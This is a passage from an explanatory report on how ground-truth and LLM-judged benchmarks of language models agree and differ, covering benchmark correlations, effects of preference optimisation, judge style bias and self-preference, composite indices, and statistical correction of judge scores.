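These results show that models are poor at predicting what experts think of a proposal. That doesn't necessarily mean they are poor at recognising good research, because each label is one researcher's opinion and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the test conditions limited both the researchers and the models. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little before deciding and couldn't search the web. More time might change both the experts' labels and the models' verdicts, so it isn't clear whether the gap between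 them would shrink.

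## Do the two kinds of benchmark agree about which model is better?

Ground-truth and LLM-judged benchmarks usually agree when one model is much better than another, but they agree less about models of similar strength. Preference optimisation can also raise a model's LLM-judged score while its ground-truth scores stay flat or fall.

### Eight leading models

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues compared how four benchmarks scored eight leading models of 2024. LiveBench and HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University, use answer keys. Arena-Hard-Auto uses a judge model, and Chatbot Arena uses human votes. With so few models, each correlation is very uncertain. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a correlation r, calculated from n models, is

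tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) ).

| Pair | Scoring | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Both keyed | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | Both by preference | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | Mixed | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | Mixed | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | Mixed | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
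| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | Mixed | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The two pairs that share a scoring method have the highest correlations, which fits the idea that keyed and judged benchmarks measure different things. But the true correlation behind the 0.40 figure could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive, and distinguishing 0.40 from zero would take about 25 models. Researchers often skip such tests. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

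The judge may also explain part of the low agreement between LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that both GPT-4 models did substantially better on Arena-Hard-Auto, whose default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. Self-preference could produce that result even if keyed and judged scoring did not generally differ.

### Larger groups of models

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, made a broader comparison. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

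τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

In their results for seven benchmarks, with each pair compared on 20 randomly chosen models, benchmarks of different kinds agree only modestly less than benchmarks of the same kind. The average Kendall's τ is 0.79 between two keyed benchmarks, 0.75 between two preference benchmarks, and 0.67 between one of each kind. So two keyed benchmarks put about 89% of model pairs in the same order, and a keyed and a preference benchmark about 84%. Because τ tends to be about 0.2 lower than the Pearson correlation that Feuer and colleagues used, the agreement here looks even stronger when compared with their figures.

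Agreement between individual pairs of benchmarks varies more than these averages. Chatbot Arena's τ was 0.76 with MMLU but 0.36 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, another ground-truth benchmark. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench both use LLM judges, yet their τ with each other (0.57) was lower than the τ of either with MMLU (0.75).

Perlitz and colleagues also built BenchBench, a software package that measures how well a benchmark agrees with the combined ranking from several others. It reports a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the usual level of agreement. Feuer and colleagues cite its leaderboard as further evidence of a divide. When benchmarks were compared with a combined ranking from keyed benchmarks, the highest score was 2.2, and the highest for a preference benchmark was 0.69. When the combined ranking came from preference benchmarks instead, the highest score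 was 1.8, and the highest for a keyed benchmark was 1.4. But Perlitz and colleagues count any z-score above −1 as agreement. If the leaderboard's scores are these z-scores, 0.69 and 1.4 are both well above that threshold.

One reason for the lower correlations among the eight leading models is that they were closer in strength. Suppose that each benchmark's score is the sum of a general ability, which both benchmarks measure, and something specific to that benchmark. If general ability has variance G across the tested models, each specific part has variance S, and all these parts are unrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks is

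G / (G + S).

With S = 1, the correlation is 0.90 for a varied group of models with G = 9 but only 0.50 for a group of similar models with G = 1, although the benchmarks are the same. Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern in real rankings, and also found that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models. However, the models' similar strength can't easily explain all the results in the table, because LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 on the same eight models.

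Benchmarks can seem to agree more than they do when the models tested differ widely in ability. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 conventional benchmarks with human preferences on more than 13,000 prompts and conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the preferences, except on safety, where the correlation was negative, and on open question answering and help with language, where it was close to zero. But the study covered only four models, all Llama 2 models of different sizes, so any two scores that improve with size would correlate. With four models, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to nearly 1.

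A strong correlation also doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same quality. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar factor that explained about half of the variation in a different collection of scores. It suggests that models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or that developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

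### Before and after preference optimisation

Testing one model before and after a single stage of training avoids much of this problem, because its size and pre-training stay the same. Feuer and colleagues did this with three versions of Llama 3 8B, each named after the collection of example answers used in its first stage of post-training. In the second stage, they trained each version on the UltraFeedback dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference optimisation. They measured the effect with SOS-Bench, their combination of 19 keyed benchmarks covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows each score before and after DPO.

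| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three models scored higher on Arena-Hard-Auto but lower on world knowledge. The margin of error for world knowledge is 0.5 points, so those losses are probably real. The margin for instruction following is about 3.5 points, and none of the changes there clearly differs from zero. Magpie's safety score rose by 5.0 points, far more than chance would explain, so it improved substantially in one area of the ground-truth tests as well as on the LLM-judged benchmark.

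Magpie and Tulu both gained about 199 points on the Elo scale, although Magpie's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 22.8 points and Tulu's by 8.1. UltraChat gained about 79 Elo points. The size of the judged gain doesn't predict the loss of knowledge, since UltraChat gained the least and lost as much knowledge as Magpie.

*OLMoE* (2024) reports a sharper contrast between two other models. DPO raised OLMo-7B's AlpacaEval win rate from 70.9% to 83.5%, but lowered its scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) from 25.0% to 9.0% and on BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) from 35.7% to 16.6%. The model OLMoE improved by a similar amount on AlpacaEval, from 69.2% to 84.0%, while its GSM8K score rose from 40.5% to 45.5% and its BIG-Bench Hard score hardly changed. Judged by AlpacaEval alone, the two training runs would have looked equally successful. Some of OLMo-7B's loss may come from marking, because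 GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard both required an exact match and DPO may have changed how the model presented its answers.

Later results show that preference optimisation needn't reduce knowledge. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to a model with about a billion parameters. Its MMLU score rose from 40.6% to 41.2% with UltraFeedback, the dataset that Feuer and colleagues used, and to 41.8% with another dataset. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), MMLU barely changed after DPO, from 46.2% to 46.4%, while IFEval rose from 40.7% to 56.2%. *EngGPT2* (2026) used a different form of preference optimisation and reported a rise from 50.7% to 57.3% on MMLU-Pro and from 53% to 70% on a mathematics competition.

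Feuer and colleagues cite earlier work that found losses only in small models, but size alone can't explain these results, because the billion-parameter model lost nothing on MMLU. The training data, the method and the starting model probably all matter. These three later comparisons used only tests with answer keys, so they don't show whether an LLM judge would have scored the improved models higher.

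### Manner or helpfulness?

A rise on Arena-Hard-Auto without a matching rise on tests with answer keys has two plausible explanations. The first is that the model has learned a style that the judge scores highly. This is credible because the judge is sensitive to style and because there is a risk of preference leakage, since GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's preference labels and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

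The second reading is that the model has become more helpful in ways that tests with answer keys don't measure. Vicuna, for example, was a better assistant than LLaMA-13B despite a nearly equal MMLU score. Magpie could likewise have become more helpful after DPO, even with slightly less knowledge.

Benchmark scores alone can't settle this, but experiments could. Experts could check the model's answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, with enough time to find factual errors. Editors could also rewrite both sets of answers in the same tone, format and length without changing the advice. If the judge's preference then disappeared, it was probably due to tone, format or length, although the editing might also have removed structure that made the advice easier to follow. The most direct test would be to give people real tasks and measure whether they did better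 with the newly trained model.

The closest evidence comes from research on search engines. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took results that research groups had submitted to TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, and reordered each system's results using Umbrela, a judge model that rates how relevant a document is to a query. Human assessors also rated the reordered results higher, so the reordering was a real improvement.

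But Umbrela's ratings greatly overstated the quality of the new results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by its ratings but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ratings. The two sets of ratings differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Both readings were therefore partly right here. The inflation may be smaller in preference optimisation, because the model doesn't consult the judge while answering.

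### Realistic questions with answer keys

The two kinds of benchmark also use different questions, and this alone could make their rankings differ. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the answer key while making the questions more like those people ask. They trained a model to find user questions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected about two million. They then used software to match each question they sampled to the one closest in meaning from 18 existing benchmarks with answer keys. MixEval has 4,000 questions. A harder version, MixEval-Hard, has 1,000 and favours questions that accurate models had got wrong.

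MixEval's ranking of models correlated at 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, and MixEval-Hard's at 0.96. The researchers also built a version that drew questions at random from the same benchmarks, in the same proportions. It agreed with Chatbot Arena much less, although its answer keys came from the same sources. The choice of questions therefore accounts for part of the gap between keyed scores and human preferences.

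A benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena depends on more than how closely its questions resemble real ones. BoolQ's yes-or-no questions come from Google searches, but its correlation with Chatbot Arena was only 0.37, compared with 0.78 for GSM8K. Ni and colleagues suspect that difficulty plays a part, and their scores support this. Among the eight models that did best on MixEval-Hard, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.88 for MixEval-Hard but only 0.45 for MixEval. MixEval's high overall correlation therefore depends heavily on the gap between strong and weak models.

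MixEval also seems to measure mainly what models learn in pre-training. When Ni and colleagues tested models before post-training, the scores correlated at 0.95 with those of the finished chat models. A close match with Chatbot Arena across many models doesn't show that MixEval would detect the kind of change that DPO made to Magpie.

Human votes give separate evidence that the choice of prompts matters. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trained a model to predict, for each prompt, which of two chat models a Chatbot Arena visitor would prefer. On 41,507 votes, a single overall ranking predicted the winner somewhat better than a coin toss. Taking the prompt into account improved the predictions further, by several times that margin.

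Judge models may be less sensitive to the topic. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking hardly changed. Changing the baseline or the judge's instructions changed it more.

### Does the gap persist?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find broad agreement, with some large exceptions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks. For the 13 models that also had Chatbot Arena ratings, the average task score had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with those ratings. A judge model graded 19 of the tasks, so this result only partly compares answer-key scores with human votes.

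Maimon and colleagues grouped the tasks into eight skills. Scores for general language understanding and specialist knowledge followed the ratings closely, but scores for numerical and factual precision and graduate-level reasoning did so only weakly. They argue that voters reward fluency and apparent confidence over qualities that take effort to check. Another possibility is that few voters ask questions that require graduate-level reasoning.

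*Olmo 3* (2025) reports both MMLU and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for nine models. The correlation between the two scores is 0.58, but it rises to 0.85 without DeepSeek-R1-32B. The table compares that model with Qwen 2.5 32B.

| Benchmark | Scoring | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Keyed | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Keyed | 70.3 | 15.7 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | Keyed | 23.8 | 36.7 |
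| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Judged | 26.2 | 81.9 |

DeepSeek-R1-32B is far better at competition mathematics, but the judge rated it far worse. It also scored lower on IFBench, a ground-truth test of instruction following, which suggests that the judge's verdict wasn't only a matter of taste. A developer could reasonably choose one model for conversation and the other for mathematics.

Benchmarks also disagree somewhat regardless of how they are scored. In Epoch AI's database, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of about 0.7 between a ground-truth benchmark and an LLM-judged one may therefore reflect a difference in subject more than a fault in either score. Epoch AI warns that its figures depend on which models each benchmark covers, and that including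 models released years apart makes agreement look stronger.

The choice of baseline can also lower agreement. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) varied the baseline in judged comparisons of 22 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges' rankings matched human rankings better when the baseline was of middling strength than when it was very strong or very weak. A better baseline might therefore remove some of the disagreement between judged benchmarks and other rankings.

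There is little direct evidence on the newest models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of multi-turn conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with four other rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.60 with Chatbot Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web. One would expect this order if conversational quality differs from expert knowledge and skill at searching. But five models form only ten pairs, so the rankings agreed on eight, seven, six and five pairs respectively, and reversing a single pair would change tau by 0.2.

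## Why are the two combined, and what does combining them offset?

Researchers combine ground-truth and LLM-judged benchmarks because the two kinds have different errors. Feuer and Hegde, for example, wanted each kind to balance the other's confounds. The errors usually don't cancel out, however. A judged score is most useful as a check on a ground-truth score, and the check works only if the reader can see both.

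### Two scores and two biases

Let q be the quality of a model's responses. If a keyed benchmark and a judged benchmark both measure q on the same scale, the model's scores are

K = q + b_K + e_K

J = q + b_J + e_J.

Each b is a bias, a systematic error in that model's score, and each e is random noise. The keyed score might be too low because the marking program misses some of the model's correct answers, and the judged score might be too high because the judge gives extra credit for the model's formatting. Adding questions reduces the noise but not the biases.

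Ignoring noise, the average of the two scores is

q + (b_K + b_J) / 2.

If the judge gives a model 10 points too many and the key is fair, the average is still 5 points too high. Averaging has diluted the bias, not removed it. The biases cancel only if they happen to be of similar size and opposite sign. Suppose that each bias has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and that the two have a correlation of ρ. The bias in the average then has a standard deviation of

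10 × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

This is 7.1 points if the biases are unrelated, 8.7 if their correlation is 0.5, and 10 if they are identical.

Subtracting the scores is more informative, because the quality drops out:

J − K = b_J − b_K + noise.

If the gap between the two scores is too large to be noise, at least one of them is biased, but the gap doesn't show which. A bias that both scores share doesn't affect the gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that either score is right.

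Agreement between the two benchmarks is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each benchmark picks the better of two models 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If they share some weaknesses, they might both be wrong in 12% of cases and both right in 72%. They would then agree more often, but be right only 86% of the time when they did.

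### Where one model's lead comes from

Feuer and Hegde's own results show how an average can hide the source of a lead. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pre-trained, on 250,000 conversations each. The user messages came from WildChat, and a different chat model wrote the answers for each copy. The table compares the copy trained on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B with the copy trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model. MT-Bench scores are divided by 10 and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates by 100, so every benchmark runs from 0 to 1.

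| Benchmark | Scoring | Qwen 72B's answers | Llama 8B's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Judged | 0.410 | 0.211 | +0.199 |
| MT-Bench | Judged | 0.686 | 0.626 | +0.060 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | Keyed | 0.40 | 0.37 | +0.03 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Keyed | 0.48 | 0.46 | +0.02 |
| MATH | Keyed | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| MixEval | Keyed | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| GPQA | Keyed | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
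| IFEval | Keyed | 0.37 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| MMLU-Pro | Keyed | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Average of all nine | | 0.405 | 0.374 | +0.031 |

The copy trained on Qwen's answers leads by 0.031. The two judged benchmarks account for about 93% of that lead, and AlpacaEval alone accounts for 71%. Each benchmark nominally has the same weight, but AlpacaEval scores vary far more across the six copies in this comparison, with a range of 28 points compared with 4 for MMLU-Pro.

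Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of that benchmark's scores across the six copies would lower the judged share to just under two thirds. That isn't clearly better, because it also magnifies noise. A 1-point difference on GPQA, where scores have a 4-point margin of error, would count as much as a 9-point difference on AlpacaEval.

On the seven keyed benchmarks, the copy trained on Qwen's answers scores an average of 0.3 points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points if the published margins are treated as independent. That difference is too small to confirm that Qwen's answers are better training data. But the keyed scores make it unlikely that the judged gain came with a large general loss of knowledge or reasoning, which the judged scores alone could not have shown.

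Part of the judged lead may come from formatting. Feuer and Hegde counted formatting elements in responses to 80 MT-Bench prompts from Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and a copy trained on each. Qwen used bold type 741 times and its copy 808 times, compared with 406 for Llama and 331 for its copy. Qwen's copy also wrote more than twice as many bulleted lists as Llama's. Its responses were only about 6% longer, so correcting for length would remove little of the difference.

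Abilities did not carry over in the same way. Feuer and Hegde tested on six benchmarks whether the better source model also produced the better copy. It did on three, as expected by chance. Training on another model's answers seems to transfer its style more readily than its skills, so a model's LLM-judged score can rise while its scores on ground-truth benchmarks stay flat.

However, formatting can't be the whole explanation. The two source models format their answers differently but were almost tied on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, while their copies scored 41.0% and 24.9%. The judge also detected some mistakes. On five MT-Bench prompts, it preferred Qwen's copy to Llama's copy but preferred the original Llama model to Qwen's copy. In four of the five, it gave factual errors as a main reason for marking Llama's copy down.

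### Four patterns

When developers change a model, they can see whether its LLM-judged and ground-truth scores both rise, both fall, or move in opposite directions. None of these patterns proves why the scores changed, but each can help developers decide what to check next.

| Judged score | Keyed scores | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | A real improvement, or training towards both kinds of benchmark | Test on new benchmarks of both kinds |
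| Rises | Stay flat or fall | A style the judge likes, or helpfulness that no key covers | Match length and formatting, then have experts check the facts |
| Stays flat or falls | Rise | Better skills that the judged prompts don't need, a clearer answer format, or contamination | Mark again with a matcher and add new questions |
| Falls | Fall | Real damage, or a fault in the output | Read the responses |

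*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) is unusually useful for such comparisons because it reports scores after each stage of post-training. It describes two open models from a project led by Swiss universities and a national computing centre. The table shows scores for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. Charter training, the last stage, aims to make the model follow a published list of principles.

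| Score | Imitation | + Reinforcement learning | + DPO | + Charter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (judged) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| MMLU | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| Average of 6 held-out benchmarks | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 |

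Reinforcement learning raised scores on the benchmarks with answer keys but left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged. This stage rewarded answers that software could verify, so there was little reason to expect the model's conversation to improve. The developers never used the six held-out benchmarks to choose between versions, so the 2-point rise on them suggests that the model hadn't just adapted to the development set. It may still have learned to format its answers so that scoring software reads them more easily, and a matcher could test this.

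DPO raised both kinds of score. On the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, AlpacaEval rose by 33.5 points, but the average response also grew from 253 tokens (words or parts of words) before DPO to 495 after its first part. Length probably accounts for only some of the gain, because the released model's length-controlled win rate is 67.2%, compared with 26.0% for its predecessor.

The results of charter training are the hardest to interpret. AlpacaEval rose by another 10 points while the held-out average fell by 0.9. About four fifths of that fall came from GPQA, on which the model scores little better than guessing, so it is weak evidence of a general loss. The drops on two development benchmarks, 3.2 points on MATH and 4.7 on a test of tool use, are more concerning.

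The average of all 37 development benchmarks rose 0.2 points. But AlpacaEval and a measure of how well the model follows the charter together added about 0.5 points to that average, so the other 35 benchmarks must have fallen by roughly 0.4 points each on average. Xu and colleagues are right that every stage raised the overall average, but a reader who saw only that average would not know that most of the other scores fell.

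In an experiment in *Olmo 3*, leaving a group of miscellaneous and previously unused prompts out of the preference-optimisation mix lowered both kinds of score. AlpacaEval fell from 45.4 to 31.2, and the average of eight keyed benchmarks fell by 5 points. The damage may be less general than these drops suggest, because three quarters of the keyed loss came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where the score fell from 68.5 to 38.6. LiveCodeBench, which also tests programming, fell only from 17.0 to 14.9, and it would probably have fallen further if the model had become much worse at programming. Perhaps the model had stopped presenting code in the form that HumanEval's software requires. Reading a few dozen responses would probably show whether it had.

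### When agreement misleads

The two kinds of benchmark can share a bias. If prompts from both have leaked into a model's training data, both scores may be too high. Clearly labelling the final answer helps a grading program find it and may also raise the score an LLM judge gives.

Adding a second LLM judge can't replace scoring against an answer key, because judges share biases. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, two judge models' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with human ratings. Inconsistent human ratings may explain part of that difference, but the judges' agreement still reflects what they have in common more than the quality of the responses.

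An average can also mix qualities that users would want to keep separate. In Feuer and Hegde's experiment, the copy trained on answers from Jamba 1.5 Mini won 25.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons and averaged about 33% on the keyed benchmarks, while the copy trained on answers from Command R+ won 13.4% and averaged about 35%. Both have a nine-benchmark average of about 0.35, which hides the first copy's much higher win rate with the judge and the second's better results on questions with known answers. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small open model, also averages seven keyed benchmarks with AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but it lists every score separately, so readers can still see such differences.

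Selective reporting can make agreement almost meaningless. Feuer and colleagues warn that developers combine different benchmarks for each new model, which leaves room for cherry-picking. Suppose that a change has no real effect, so that each score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. A keyed and a judged benchmark chosen in advance will both rise 25% of the time. But a developer who runs four of each kind can find at least one of each that rose in

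(1 − 1/2⁴)² = 88%

of cases, if the results are independent. Reporting just those two would look like confirmation from two separate methods.

Developers can also openly train towards both kinds of score. Feuer and Hegde later built a training mix from 246,750 conversations with Qwen's answers, 99,800 questions from MMLU's training material and 20,000 algebra problems. They chose Qwen's answers because they had produced strong benchmark results, and added the other material to improve knowledge and mathematics. The resulting model did well on both kinds of benchmark, which they regard as robust support for the mix. But they had used the same benchmarks to choose the data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement on new benchmarks would be.

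*Olmo 3* has a similar overlap between training and evaluation. During reinforcement learning, programs checked answers in mathematics and code, while an LLM judge scored open-ended answers from 1 to 10 using a reference answer. GPT-4.1 chose the best and worst of four responses for some of the preference pairs used to train the Instruct models, and it was also the judge on AlpacaEval. The developers tried GPT-5 for choosing pairs, but GPT-4.1 gave better results. If that comparison included AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 had an advantage, because it was judging models trained on its own preferences.

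Held-out benchmarks reduce this problem, but only for the kind of scoring they use. All six of Apertus 1.5's held-out benchmarks have answer keys. Their results show that much of the improvement on benchmarks with answer keys carries over to other questions, but there is no held-out judge to test whether the gain on AlpacaEval also carries over.

### How current evaluations weight the two

Reports on open models usually include few LLM-judged benchmarks. AlpacaEval is the only one among the 16 benchmarks in *Olmo 3*'s main table and the 19 in Apertus 1.5's release tables. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model beats EuroLLM 9B, another open model, on 17 of those 19 benchmarks, but it loses 47.2% to 64.9% on AlpacaEval, the only one that tests open-ended conversation. A reader who counts wins could easily overlook that loss.

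Judged scores are also harder to keep comparable over time. Xu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of the release tables because its judge model was unavailable for those runs. *Olmo 3* replaced AlpacaEval's original judge with GPT-4.1 to make the evaluation more reliable and cut its costs by about 90%, so its scores can't be compared directly with older ones. The Olmo team dislikes the style of many high-scoring responses but still uses the benchmark because a good score brings a small laboratory attention and few other benchmarks test conversation.

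The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives judges a larger role. Version 5, announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), combines nine evaluations. Questions that are private or have withheld answers now make up 60% of its weight, which makes the index harder to train towards. The table groups the evaluations by scoring method, using the weights from Artificial Analysis's published methodology.

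| Evaluation | Weight | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Tests |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tests |
| CritPt v2, hard problems | 10% | A grading server |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Programs that check the result |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | A matcher |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | A matcher |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Tests and a judge with a rubric |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Judges, with a rubric and pairwise comparisons |
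| GDP.pdf | 5% | A judge with a rubric |

By this count, 65% of the index is keyed, 20% is judged and 15% is a mixture.

FrontierCode avoids some of the problems with averaging its two parts by giving zero to any code change that fails an essential check, so good style can't make up for broken code. Under a plain average, code that doesn't work but gets 90% for style from the judge would score 45%. The rule also makes some of the judge's mistakes more serious, because the rubric contains essential criteria too, and one wrong verdict on these can reduce a good solution's score to zero.

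AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long business projects, produces an Elo rating. The index converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with

(rating − 500) / 2,000.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating, 1,812, which converts to 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to its index score. Because the rating has a weight of 15%, one index point corresponds to about 133 Elo points, the lead of a model that wins 68% of its comparisons. A bias of that size would be large, but it would be enough to erase the lead of the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scores 58 on the index to GPT-6 Astra's 57.

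The choice of weights could do the same. Opus 5.5 is 4 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by 1.2 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour. Neither set of weights is the correct one, and a buyer who needs a model for scientific work has good reason to prefer the second set.

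Artificial Analysis tries to limit self-preference in AA-Briefcase by dividing the verdicts among judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The other evaluations with a judge or matcher (GDP.pdf, FrontierCode's rubric, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond) each use a single OpenAI model, and together they make up 45% of the index. If those graders share a bias, it could affect the keyed and judged parts in the same direction, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

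The effect on the keyed parts is probably small, because a matcher only has to compare an answer with a reference. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for three of its evaluations. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, more than the current gap between first and second place.

### The case for leaving judges out

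LiveBench uses only questions with answer keys. If the aim is to measure correctness, there is a good argument for this. Suppose that the bias in a keyed score has a standard deviation of 3 points and the bias in a judged score has one of 10, and that the two are independent. The bias in their plain average then has a standard deviation of

√(3² + 10²) / 2 = 5.2 points.

The average is less accurate than the keyed score alone. A plain average improves on the keyed score only if the judge's standard deviation is less than √3 (about 1.7) times the keyed score's. The best weighting in this example would put 92% on the keyed score and reduce the error only from 3 points to 2.9. To find that weighting, the evaluator would have to know the size of both biases, which is rarely possible.

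Feuer and colleagues object in *Style Outweighs Substance* that an LLM judge replaces an explainable measure with an opaque one, and that high costs keep judged benchmarks small. Their ground-truth alternative, SOS-Bench, has 152,380 questions, while the LLM-judged Arena-Hard-Auto has 500. They expect some of these problems to shrink as models become cheaper, but someone will always have to decide what the judge should value.

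A benchmark without a judge still depends on people's decisions about what to value. For example, Feuer and colleagues treat a model as more honest if it does better on tests of world knowledge. They acknowledge that honesty involves more than knowledge, and a well-informed model can still mislead people. An answer key makes the scoring objective, but calling the result honesty is still a judgment.

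The calculation above also assumes that both scores measure the same quality. A 10-point judge bias is a serious fault in an algebra test, but a letter of advice or a training plan may have no answer key, so leaving out the judge means leaving out the task. LiveBench therefore measures a narrower range of abilities more dependably. Feuer and colleagues presented SOS-Bench as a complement to judged benchmarks, and Feuer used both kinds together the following year.

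Reporting the ground-truth and LLM-judged scores separately keeps most of the advantage of not using a judge, because readers who care only about correctness can ignore the judged score. They can't do this with a single composite score unless its components and weights are also published.

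## Can a small set of verified labels correct a judge's scores?

Evaluators can correct a judge's score instead of reporting it beside a score from an answer key. They verify a sample of responses, by hand or against an answer key, and compare the judge's verdicts on that sample with the verified labels. This tells them how often the judge errs in each direction, so they can adjust its score on the unverified responses. The correction can remove much of a judge's bias, but it needs labels for each tested model. It also saves less labelling than one might hope, especially when the tested model is as good as the judge.

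### Working back from the judge's errors

Suppose that a judge accepts or rejects each response. Its sensitivity is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong responses that it rejects. The accepted responses include correct ones and wrong ones that the judge missed, so

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

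true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 70% of a model's responses, the true share of correct responses is (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 60%. Of 100 responses, 60 are correct, and the judge accepts 54 of them. It also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 70.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judged benchmarks in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It also works for win rates if "correct" is replaced by "preferred by people". If the judge gives marks on a scale, evaluators need to know how often answers with each true mark receive each possible mark from the judge, which takes many more labels.

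Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. With a J of 0.5, as in the example, models with true rates of 40%, 60% and 90% get judged rates of 60%, 70% and 85%. The gaps shrink by half, but the order stays correct as long as the judge has the same error rates for every model.

A judge may be more lenient with one model than with another, perhaps because of self-preference or because one model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the specificity is only 0.5 for a second model, the same judged score of 70% corresponds to a true rate of 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. The two models have equal judged scores, but their true rates differ by 10 points. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

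### The margin of error

The corrected score depends on chance in the labelled sample as well as in the judged responses. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, Lee and colleagues give its variance as

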